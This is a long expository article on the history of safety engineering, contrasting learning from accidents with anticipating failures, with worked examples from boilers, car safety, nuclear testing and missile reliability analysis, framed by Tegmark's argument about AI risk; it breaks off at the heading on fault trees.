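# Safety Engineering: Anticipating Failure and Learning from Accidents, from Early Cars to Advanced AI

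## Two ways to make a technology safe

Safety engineers try to keep machines, plants and vehicles from harming people, and they do this in two ways. They can put a technology into use, watch where it fails and correct it, or they can work out beforehand how it might fail and build in protection before anyone depends on it. Boilers and cars became safer mainly through corrections after accidents. The designers of missiles, nuclear reactors and spacecraft put more effort into analysis in advance, because they could not tolerate many failures.

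Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, applied this contrast to AI in *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, a 2017 essay for NPR. He wrote that people invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and the seat belt after accidents with cars. He thinks learning from mistakes worked well enough while technology was weak, but he calls it an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, since even one mistake would be unacceptable. In his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he added the traffic light and the airbag to his examples, and urged his audience to plan ahead and get things right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll get".

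Tegmark's model is the Apollo programme. He told the audience that before NASA launched astronauts on top of explosive fuel tanks to a place where nobody could help them, its people thought systematically through everything that could go wrong. He credits the success of the Moon landing to this work. He also uses the example to answer critics who see talk of AI risk as scaremongering, since nobody would call the Apollo planners alarmist.

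The distinction is older. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, observed that most decisions are reactions to something that has already happened, and that people then depend on their capacity to cope. They wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Unlike Tegmark, Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that learning from error how to recover in better shape is usually the better strategy, though he granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. On that reading, the disagreement is mostly about how many technologies resemble nuclear weapons, and the long argument over AI is about whether AI is one of them.

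### The terms, and how the two approaches mix

A loose carpet on the top step of a staircase is a *hazard*, a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. If a tenant slips on it but grabs the banister and stays upright, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A visitor who slips, falls and breaks a wrist has had an *accident*, an unintended event that causes harm. Both are *incidents*, the term for any reportable unintended event.

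*Reactive safety* means finding and correcting dangers after they have caused accidents or near misses. A landlord who nails down a stair carpet after a tenant falls is practising reactive safety, and so is one who does it after a tenant slips without being hurt. *Proactive safety* means finding and correcting dangers through analysis and testing before anyone uses the system, as when a landlord tries every step before letting the house.

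Most real safety programmes both anticipate failures and learn from accidents. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which drew on decades of research into industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explains how the balance depends on the frequency and severity of accidents. Injuries at work are small and frequent, so managers can use injury statistics to guide safety measures. Aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are rarer and worse, so designers make improvements by analysing the latest major accident. The acceptable time between reactor meltdowns is so long that designers cannot wait to learn from them and need predictive models. Rasmussen pointed out that a single workplace usually contains several kinds of hazard, so a company needs several strategies at once.

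The United States combined the two approaches unusually well in regulating recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genetic material from one organism into another. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe the case in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the country regulated five risky technologies. In the mid-1970s many people feared that the research would release new epidemic diseases. Regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments, graded the others by danger and required containment to match. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios under laboratory control, concentrating on the bacterial strain that most experiments used. As those results came in and more experiments passed without incident, regulators relaxed the rules step by step. Morone and Woodhouse thought this process was close to ideal, but conceded that the hazard was easier to contain and test than the others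 they studied.

### What learning from accidents requires

Morone and Woodhouse describe learning from error as trying something, observing the outcome, and trying something new to correct whatever went wrong. For this to work, someone has to notice the failure, people have to survive it, and investigators have to find its cause. The correction also has to arrive before the failure has spread, and future cases have to resemble past ones. In the American history of pesticides, which Morone and Woodhouse trace from the 1860s, these conditions sometimes held and sometimes failed.

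Beekeepers began to lose bees soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides. Orchardists needed the bees for pollination, so they had a reason to listen to the beekeepers. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were advising farmers to spray only after the trees had bloomed, and orchardists quickly complied. The loss was visible, the beekeepers had a reason to report it, the test was simple, and the remedy cost little.

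People took far longer to notice the damage to the soil. A few early tests were worrying, but more reassuring ones got wider publicity, and the immediate effect farmers saw was a larger usable crop. By the 1920s some orchard soils held 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. Persuasive evidence that DDT, a synthetic insecticide, was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and for lead and asbestos it took longer. People discover a loose stair carpet the first time someone trips on it, but asbestos in the ceiling causes no such immediate accident.

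People can also notice harm without knowing its cause. When illness spread through southern New Jersey and Philadelphia in 1925, newspapers wrongly attributed it to spray residues on fruit. Federal inspectors investigated and found apples with very high residues, so the mistaken diagnosis uncovered a real problem, but it would not have helped the people who were already ill.

Tegmark's argument rests mainly on whether anyone survives to correct the mistake. A catastrophe large enough to end a society would leave nobody to do so. Other damage leaves people who can learn from it but can repair little of it. For example, a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover, and an extinct species does not come back.

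A subtler difficulty is that a technology becomes harder to fix as it spreads. A landlord can repair one staircase in an afternoon, but a builder who has laid the same carpet in ten thousand houses has to find them all and persuade the owners to allow the repair. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, discusses a general form of this problem known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British historian of science David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people know too little about its harms to control it well. Once they know enough, businesses and users depend on it and resist control. The article rejects the strictest form of the dilemma. Americans began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, yet the controls did catch up. The article adds that this counts as a success only if the environment can withstand the damage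 in the meantime without suddenly collapsing.

Finally, experience goes out of date. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there, so farmers could no longer rely on early good results to predict what the next spraying would do. Rasmussen saw the same problem in industry, where technology was changing much faster than management, and legislation changed even more slowly. Statistics about the last decade's equipment are a poor guide to machines that work on different principles.

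Even so, Morone and Woodhouse found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected. Long delays slowed the learning but did not stop it. By the 1980s, the expected daily intake of malathion, one of the less persistent replacements for DDT, was below 1 per cent of the official tolerance limit in the United States. They also wrote that the ecosystem had so far withstood pesticides better than anyone could reasonably expect, and regulators cannot count on the same luck with a new technology.

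### What anticipation requires

Finding failures in advance requires a good model of the system that covers its parts, its surroundings and the ways a disturbance can travel through it. Rasmussen argues that power stations and chemical plants suit such analysis because their hazards are well defined and the structure of the plant limits the course an accident can take. For less structured work, he judged in 1997 that methods for identifying the limits of safe operation still needed research.

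The model can be good even when the technology is new. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects of a novel product come from flows of energy and material that scientists already understand. A new engine may be hard to predict in most respects even though the pollutants in its exhaust behave like those from any other engine. The article says risks are harder to control when the cause of harm is new, when the danger depends on how people respond to an invention, or when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities.

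A model that is accurate when a plant opens can also be wrong ten years later. Hazardous plants commonly rely on *defence in depth*, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure leads to harm. If workers bypass one layer, the others still prevent harm, so nothing visible happens. Rasmussen warned that the layers tend to decay together, unnoticed, when a plant is under pressure to save money. He therefore wanted analysts to state their assumptions, so that the people running a plant could check whether those assumptions still held.

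Engineers next need a way to search for failures that nobody has seen, and experiments give them limited help. Morone and Woodhouse explain that nobody could learn how reactor accidents behave by deliberately melting down a large reactor, because a meltdown can follow many courses and one test would reveal only a few of them. Smaller tests answered narrower questions. Many had feared that letting the water boil in a reactor would make it unstable, but when researchers tried this in small experimental reactors in the early 1950s, the reactors proved controllable. The industry began to design boiling-water reactors after this result. In July 1985 a team at Idaho Falls cut off the coolant to a small reactor to study the fission products that a serious accident releases. Such tests left large uncertainties about the overall risk, which engineers could reduce only by reasoning about combinations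 of failures on paper.

No search for possible failures will find all of them. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), a textbook that draws on safety engineering for its principles of managing AI risk, discusses "black swans", events that are essentially unpredictable beforehand. Older industries have responded by limiting damage as well as trying to prevent failure. American reactor designers made the containment building strong enough to withstand the worst accident they considered credible, whatever its initial cause, though they still had to judge which accidents were credible.

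Analysis also does no good unless somebody has the authority to act on it. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence suggesting that it caused nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval only after workers at the Texas factory that made the chemical developed severe nervous disorders and the press took up the story. Regulators also need enough staff. In the 1980s the agency could closely examine only a few dozen pesticide chemicals a year, although the law by then required manufacturers to prove their products safe enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation have had an easier task in one respect, because technically competent organisations run a relatively small number of standardised or closely watched facilities.

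### How little a clean record proves

When people have no accident to learn from and no analysis they trust, they often rely on the system's record of running many times without anything going wrong. They can use a simple calculation to work out how much this record should reassure them.

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through one use is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure probability would make a long clean run very unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

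(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

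After 1,000 trials without a failure, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in no more than 0.3 per cent of uses (3/1,000), or about once in 333. The record alone supports no stronger claim at that level of confidence. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would pass all 1,000 trials about 37 per cent of the time. To support a claim of one failure in a million uses at the same level of confidence, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute, day and night.

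| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The true risk may be far below this upper bound, which holds only while the trials resemble later use. A tenant who has climbed the stairs 1,000 times in daylight has learned little about the risk to a visitor coming down in the dark, and if the landlord fits a new carpet, the count starts again from zero.

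Designers of very safe systems reduce the number of trials they need by splitting the problem up. Suppose that harm can occur only if two separate defences fail together, and that each has passed 3,000 clean trials. The upper bound on each defence's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the defences fail independently, multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in a million for both failing together, after 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. This figure is cautious, because combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Rasmussen describes the safety of nuclear plants this way, saying that operators can check each defence by experience, though nobody can wait to observe all of them failing at once. The weak point is the assumption of independence. A flood or the loss of a shared power supply may disable both defences together, which engineers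 call a *common-cause failure*, and testing each defence separately would never reveal it.

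## Boilers and cars: safety learned from accidents, 1800s to 1990s

Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century. Pressure keeps the water in a boiler liquid at temperatures far above 100°C. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam almost at once, expanding more than a thousandfold. The blast can wreck the surrounding building.

The historian John G. Burke described early American work on boiler explosions in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, ran experiments on boilers with federal money, and in 1836 it proposed a law requiring inspections. Congress passed a weak steamboat law in 1838. By 1848 explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people. In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law, which required pressure tests and licensed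 engineers.

Boilers on land remained outside these laws. *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), records that no state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century. Insurers acted before the states did. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. Design World recounts that businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company a year later. Hartford inspected the boilers it insured, and it had good reason to inspect them well because it had to pay for explosions.

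Inspection helped, but owners were also running their boilers at higher pressures. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives a typical pressure of 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, when the country had some 100,000 boilers. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, ASME's first decade, or roughly one in 500 each year. ASME issued a code for testing boilers in 1884, but owners were free to ignore it.

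On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The factory had been using an older boiler while workers serviced the newer one. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) described the disaster in the Hartford company's magazine, *The Locomotive*. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, seventy-one years after the Franklin Institute's proposal. ASME began work on a national code in 1911 and published it in 1915, and states gradually wrote it into law.

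One of the code's basic rules limited the working pressure *P* of a cylindrical shell:

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

Here *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of solid plate, *R* the radius of the shell and *F* a safety factor, normally 5. For half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a radius of 36 inches and a seam 70 per cent as strong as the plate, the calculated bursting pressure is about 535 pounds per square inch, and the code allowed about 107. The margin covered rust, poor riveting and hidden cracks. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in an overlapping seam for the Brockton explosion, and the code restricted such seams to small boilers. Engineers had learned these rules from explosions, and builders could now apply them before a boiler was first used.

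### Deaths per mile, 1925 to 2025

Cars killed many more Americans than boilers did. Americans drove ten times as far in 1997 as in the mid-1920s, so safety researchers usually compare deaths with distance travelled. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. Heavy Duty Trucking reports a rate of 5.5 for 1966, the year Congress first regulated car design. The latest full-year figure is 1.10, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

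| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 18 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1997 | 1.7 |
| 2014 | 1.08 (lowest year on record) |
| 2021 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 1.10 (early estimate) |

In 1925 there was one road death for every 5.6 million miles driven, and in 2025 one for every 91 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, although the first-quarter rate is usually lower than the full-year rate.

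CDC presents this decline as a public health achievement and dates systematic safety work from the 1960s. Richter, Barach and colleagues called it a failure in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*, noting that most of the fall came before 1966 and that annual deaths had stopped falling after 1991. The first point is correct but not decisive, because the death rate per mile fell by just under 3 per cent a year from 1925 to 1966 and by nearly 4 per cent a year from then to 1997. The rate had also been rising for five years when Congress acted. The record looks much worse when measured against population. PBS found almost the same death rate per head in 1997 as in 1921. People were driving many more miles, which offset the fall in deaths per mile.

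### Crash research and the three-point belt

Early safety campaigns focused on preventing collisions. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, wanted to know why some people lived through crashes. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. They had landed on things that gave way, such as soft earth or a metal roof, which stopped them over a longer distance and spread the force across the body.

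The distance matters because a person who slows evenly from speed *v* to rest over distance *d* undergoes a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). At 30 miles an hour, stopping in 5 centimetres against a hard dashboard means a deceleration of about 180 times the acceleration of gravity (180 g), while stopping over 50 centimetres reduces it to about 18 g. In December 1954 John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, survived a peak of about 46 g while strapped to a rocket sled. A strong seat belt can likewise make a crash survivable by holding people to their seats, so that they slow down with the car as its front crumples.

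Lap belts left the chest and head free to swing forward. DeHaven and Roger Griswold had patented a harness with a shoulder strap, but its buckle sat over the abdomen. Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at Saab, joined Volvo in 1958 and designed a belt that ran across the chest and lap, fastened low beside the hip, and could be buckled with one hand. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. In 1967 Bohlin reported on 28,000 Swedish accidents in which unbelted people had died at all speeds but no belted person had died below 60 miles an hour.

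### The 1966 law and Haddon's matrix

In 1965 the American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. It began with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car prone to going out of control. Nader also criticised the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident, according to ABC 17 News. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised before a Senate committee. In September 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for vehicles and highways, and the first vehicle standards took effect in 1968.

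William Haddon, a public health physician, became the first director of the agency that is now NHTSA. He studied injury much as epidemiologists study disease, looking at the person, the thing that causes the harm and the surroundings. He then considered each of these before, during and after the crash. The resulting grid, known as Haddon's matrix, gives nine places to look for a remedy.

Suppose that a man drives home drunk at night, misses an unlit bend and hits a utility pole. His chest strikes a rigid steering column, and he bleeds for an hour before help arrives. An investigator who asks only who caused the crash will blame the driver and stop there. Haddon's matrix turns up other chances to save him:

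| | People | Car | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Police stop him for drink-driving | Stability control helps him hold the bend | Reflectors and edge lines show him the bend |
| During | He is wearing his belt | The steering column gives way under his chest | The pole breaks off at its base |
| After | A passenger knows how to slow the bleeding | The fuel tank stays intact, so no fire starts | An ambulance quickly takes him to a surgeon |

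Several of these remedies work even if drivers keep making the same mistakes. They also let designers apply lessons from past accidents to protect people in later ones. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, began its own crash tests in 1995 and based them on the circumstances that were causing the most deaths and injuries.

### The belt was known long before it was common

Tegmark's short history of the car, in which people had accidents and then invented the seat belt, leaves out the slowest step, which was getting people to wear it. Federal standards required belts in new American cars from 1968. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing them compulsory in 1970. In 1974, American regulators required that new cars not start until people in the front seats buckled up, but drivers hated this and Congress banned the requirement within months. In 1981, only about 11 per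 cent of Americans were wearing seat belts.

In 1984 the federal government said it would require airbags or automatic belts unless states covering two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. This gave car manufacturers a reason to lobby for such laws, and New York passed the first that year. By 1997 belt use had reached 68 per cent. The CDC reports that use rose at least one and a half times after states let police stop a car solely because someone in it was unbelted, and death rates fell by 13 to 46 per cent.

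*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, by NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane, estimates that safety technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, the greatest increase in the period from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes the increase to the belt laws. Bohlin's design was by then a quarter of a century old, so engineers had not needed more accidents to learn what to build. As with factory boilers, the delay was in acting on what they knew.

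### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Nobody can observe prevented deaths, so he infers their number from the deaths that occurred.

NHTSA estimates how much each safety device cuts the risk of death by comparing crashes of cars built just before and just after manufacturers introduced it. In Kahane's example of drivers in head-on collisions with other vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns reduce deaths by 12.1 per cent, three-point belts reduce the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, and airbags reduce those that still remain by 25.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 drivers who would have died in 1960-style cars without belts, 879 would still die with the improved column alone, 510 with the column and belt, and 381 with all three.

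The model then runs this calculation in reverse. If records show 381 belted drivers killed in cars with all three devices, the number who would have died without them is

381 / [(1 − 0.253) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.121)] ≈ 1,000

Subtracting the 381 actual deaths gives 619 lives saved. Kahane repeats the calculation for other kinds of crash, vehicle and device, and adds up the results for each year. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the total lives saved, energy-absorbing steering for 79,989, frontal airbags for 42,856 and improved door locks for 42,135.

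Kahane calls the method a leap of faith, because nobody can identify the individual survivors. The method also assumes that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the devices. He concedes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people. The order in which the model removes the devices changes each device's share of the lives saved, but not the total.

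NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that the technology cost about $1 trillion over those years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, including the value of avoided losses in quality of life. They attribute 63 per cent of the net benefit to federal requirements and the rest to manufacturers' voluntary improvements.

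### Roads, medicine and drink-driving laws

Kahane's figures also suggest that vehicle technology and belt use produced roughly half of the fall in deaths per mile between 1960 and 2012, and that other changes produced the rest. He calculates that 28,298 occupants of cars and light trucks would have died in 1960 without any safety technology, and 49,214 in 2012. The Federal Highway Administration counted about 719 billion miles of driving in 1960 and 2,969 billion in 2012. Deaths per mile would therefore have fallen by about 58 per cent even if cars had stayed as they were in 1960 and nobody had worn a belt. Vehicle technology and belt use cut the remaining deaths by 56 per cent.

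Highway engineers made roads safer by marking bends, separating oncoming lanes, and installing guardrails and poles that break on impact. Emergency services and surgeons saved people who would once have died of their injuries. Deaths in crashes involving alcohol fell by 39 per cent between 1982 and the late 1990s, after states toughened their laws and raised the drinking age, though people were also drinking less. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* lists drink-driving laws and restrictions on new teenage drivers alongside changes to the car itself. The baby boomers also grew out of their most dangerous driving years in the 1970s.

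### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the 1966 law had saved any lives. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks. He used data from the years before regulation to predict deaths afterwards, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

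The epidemiologist Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had mixed regulated cars with vehicles the standards did not cover. Later trends also went against Peltzman's prediction about pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths per head of population fell by 41 per cent from 1975 to 1997, although safer streets may explain part of that. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the theory more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), comparing belt use and deaths across American states as laws came in. They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than NHTSA's estimates implied, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

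Peltzman's effect does seem to occur with some devices. In a Munich experiment in the 1980s, researchers compared taxis with and without antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and observers found that drivers with the new brakes drove more aggressively. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that NHTSA also found no reduction in deaths from antilock brakes. Drivers notice better brakes on every trip and can use them to go faster, but they feel little benefit from a seat belt until they crash. The evidence supports Peltzman's mechanism in some cases, but not his conclusion that it cancelled the gains from regulation.

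### Airbags that killed

Engineers designed the first generation of American airbags to protect adults who would not wear seat belts. The federal test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so the bag had to inflate in about a twentieth of a second, before the dummy reached the dashboard. A child leaning forward, a baby in a rear-facing seat, or a short driver sitting near the wheel could be close enough for the bag to strike while it was still expanding.

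NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags. Most of the victims were passengers, and over 90 per cent of those passengers were infants and children, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing seats. Kahane's estimate of lives saved by airbags is about 150 times as large, but many of those killed would have survived the same crash in a car without airbags.

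Evidence of the danger dated from 1974, when Swedish researchers reported that inflating air bags had killed some of the anaesthetised pigs that stood in for small children in their tests. American regulators nonetheless kept a test designed around an adult man until children had died. They then told parents to put children in the back seat, and in 1997 changed the test so that manufacturers could fit less forceful bags. A rule in 2000 added tests with dummies representing infants, young children and small women, and all new cars had to meet it by the 2007 model year. Manufacturers responded with bags that inflate more gently or stay switched off when a child is in the seat.

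### The Wright brothers and survivable crashes

The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* describes a pattern in which technology comes first and safety later. Boilers and cars fit this pattern, but some early inventors tried to learn from failure without being killed. Orville and Wilbur Wright took up flying after hearing that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had lost control, fallen and broken his neck. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* reconstructs their method, which was to master control before adding power.

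The Wright brothers spent years working on gliders, which they sometimes flew like kites from the ground so that a crash could damage only the machine. When they flew in the gliders themselves, they stayed low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Wilbur reasoned that a pilot who could control the machine in all conditions could descend slowly and land safely if the engine failed. The brothers also discarded unreliable published data on lift and made their own measurements in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley prioritized engine power, and his last test aircraft crashed into the water.

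The Wrights still learned by trial and error, but they arranged their trials so that they would survive most errors. In 1908, however, Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army. The crash badly injured him and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The brothers also had the advantage of facing an obvious danger, unlike the early X-ray technicians who calibrated their machines with their bare hands. Many of those technicians later needed amputations.

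## Missiles, reactors and Apollo: analysing failure in advance, 1942 to 1972

From the 1940s, American engineers began to build weapons, reactors and spacecraft. They could not rely on learning from accidents, as car designers did, because one failure could destroy a very expensive machine or contaminate a large area. They could also run only a few full trials, so they had to look for possible failures on paper first.

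### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The most extreme case arose in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make light nuclei in the air and water fuse, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). If each fusion released enough heat to set off more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe", and that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than taking the chance.

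Nobody could settle the question by experiment. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, worked on the question before the first test in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague set out a full calculation in report LA-602, but finished it only in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded.

They compared the energy that nuclear reactions would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they collide and react. Free electrons in the hot air emit radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation carries energy out of the hot region because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

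Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the team chose the most dangerous plausible value at each step. They assumed that every close collision caused a reaction and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought likely. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. A bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had fissioned about one kilogram.

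The team concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and that further work was highly desirable.

Weapon designers did much worse on a less extreme question, how powerful a bomb would be, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the best guess for the test, called Castle Bravo, was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013) calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

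Many histories attribute the error to an overlooked reaction. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. Its designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and these histories say they failed to realise that lithium-7 would produce it too. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold.

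Even so, Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. When its scientists simulated the explosion with modern codes, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and a colleague at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented materials under extreme pressure, and think the cause may never be fully understood.

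The LA-602 team had an easier problem in one respect, because they needed only to show that losses exceeded gains. They could skew every uncertain number towards danger and check whether the conclusion still held. The Bravo designers had to predict the actual size of an explosion, and their range of 4 to 8 megatons was too narrow given how little they knew.

### Too many parts and too few launches

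Missile engineers faced a more ordinary problem, which was that their missiles kept failing. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, credits early reliability theory to military rocket engineers, in particular Robert Lusser, who had worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb and later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama. Suppose that a missile works only if all of its *n* parts work, and that the parts fail independently. Its reliability *R* is then the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

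*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

A missile with 1,000 parts that each work 99.9 per cent of the time will work about 37 per cent of the time. For the missile to work 99 per cent of the time, each part could fail no more than about once in 100,000 launches.

Engineers could not prove such figures by launching missiles. In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers expected the first crewed Apollo flight to come after about 25 launches of the Saturn C-1 rocket. In a passage preserved by the online archive Yarchive, the panel wrote that much depended on whether engineers could demonstrate reliability in this "rather small number of tests". Even 25 launches without a failure would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rocket's failure rate was below about 11 per cent.

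Waiting for accidents to reveal hazards was also killing people and destroying missiles. In 1963 and 1964 four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos during propellant-loading exercises. In August 1965 a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In 1949 the American military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). An analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways each part can fail, called its *failure modes*. The analyst then works out how each failure would affect nearby equipment and the whole system, judges how serious the result would be, and recommends a remedy.

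Take a chemical plant in which an electric pump circulates cooling water around a vessel. The chemicals inside give off heat as they react, and if the cooling stops, the vessel can burst. Three rows of an FMEA for the pump might read:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the pump | Effect on the vessel | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Winding burns out | Pump stops at once | Vessel overheats within minutes and may burst | Catastrophic | Add backup pumps that start automatically |
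| Shaft seal | Seal wears out | Water leaks towards the motor | Cooling stops if the motor gets wet | Critical | Shield the motor and fit a leak alarm |
| Inlet strainer | Dirt clogs the mesh | Flow falls over several days | Vessel runs warm | Marginal | Fit a pressure gauge and clean the mesh monthly |

A full analysis has a row for every failure mode and can have thousands of rows. Carmakers later ranked the failure modes by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplying the scores. The ranking can mislead, because a failure that kills people but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 4.

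FMEA covers single failures thoroughly. But analysts normally consider one failure at a time, so they can miss accidents that happen only when two or three failures combine.

### Fault trees and shared causes

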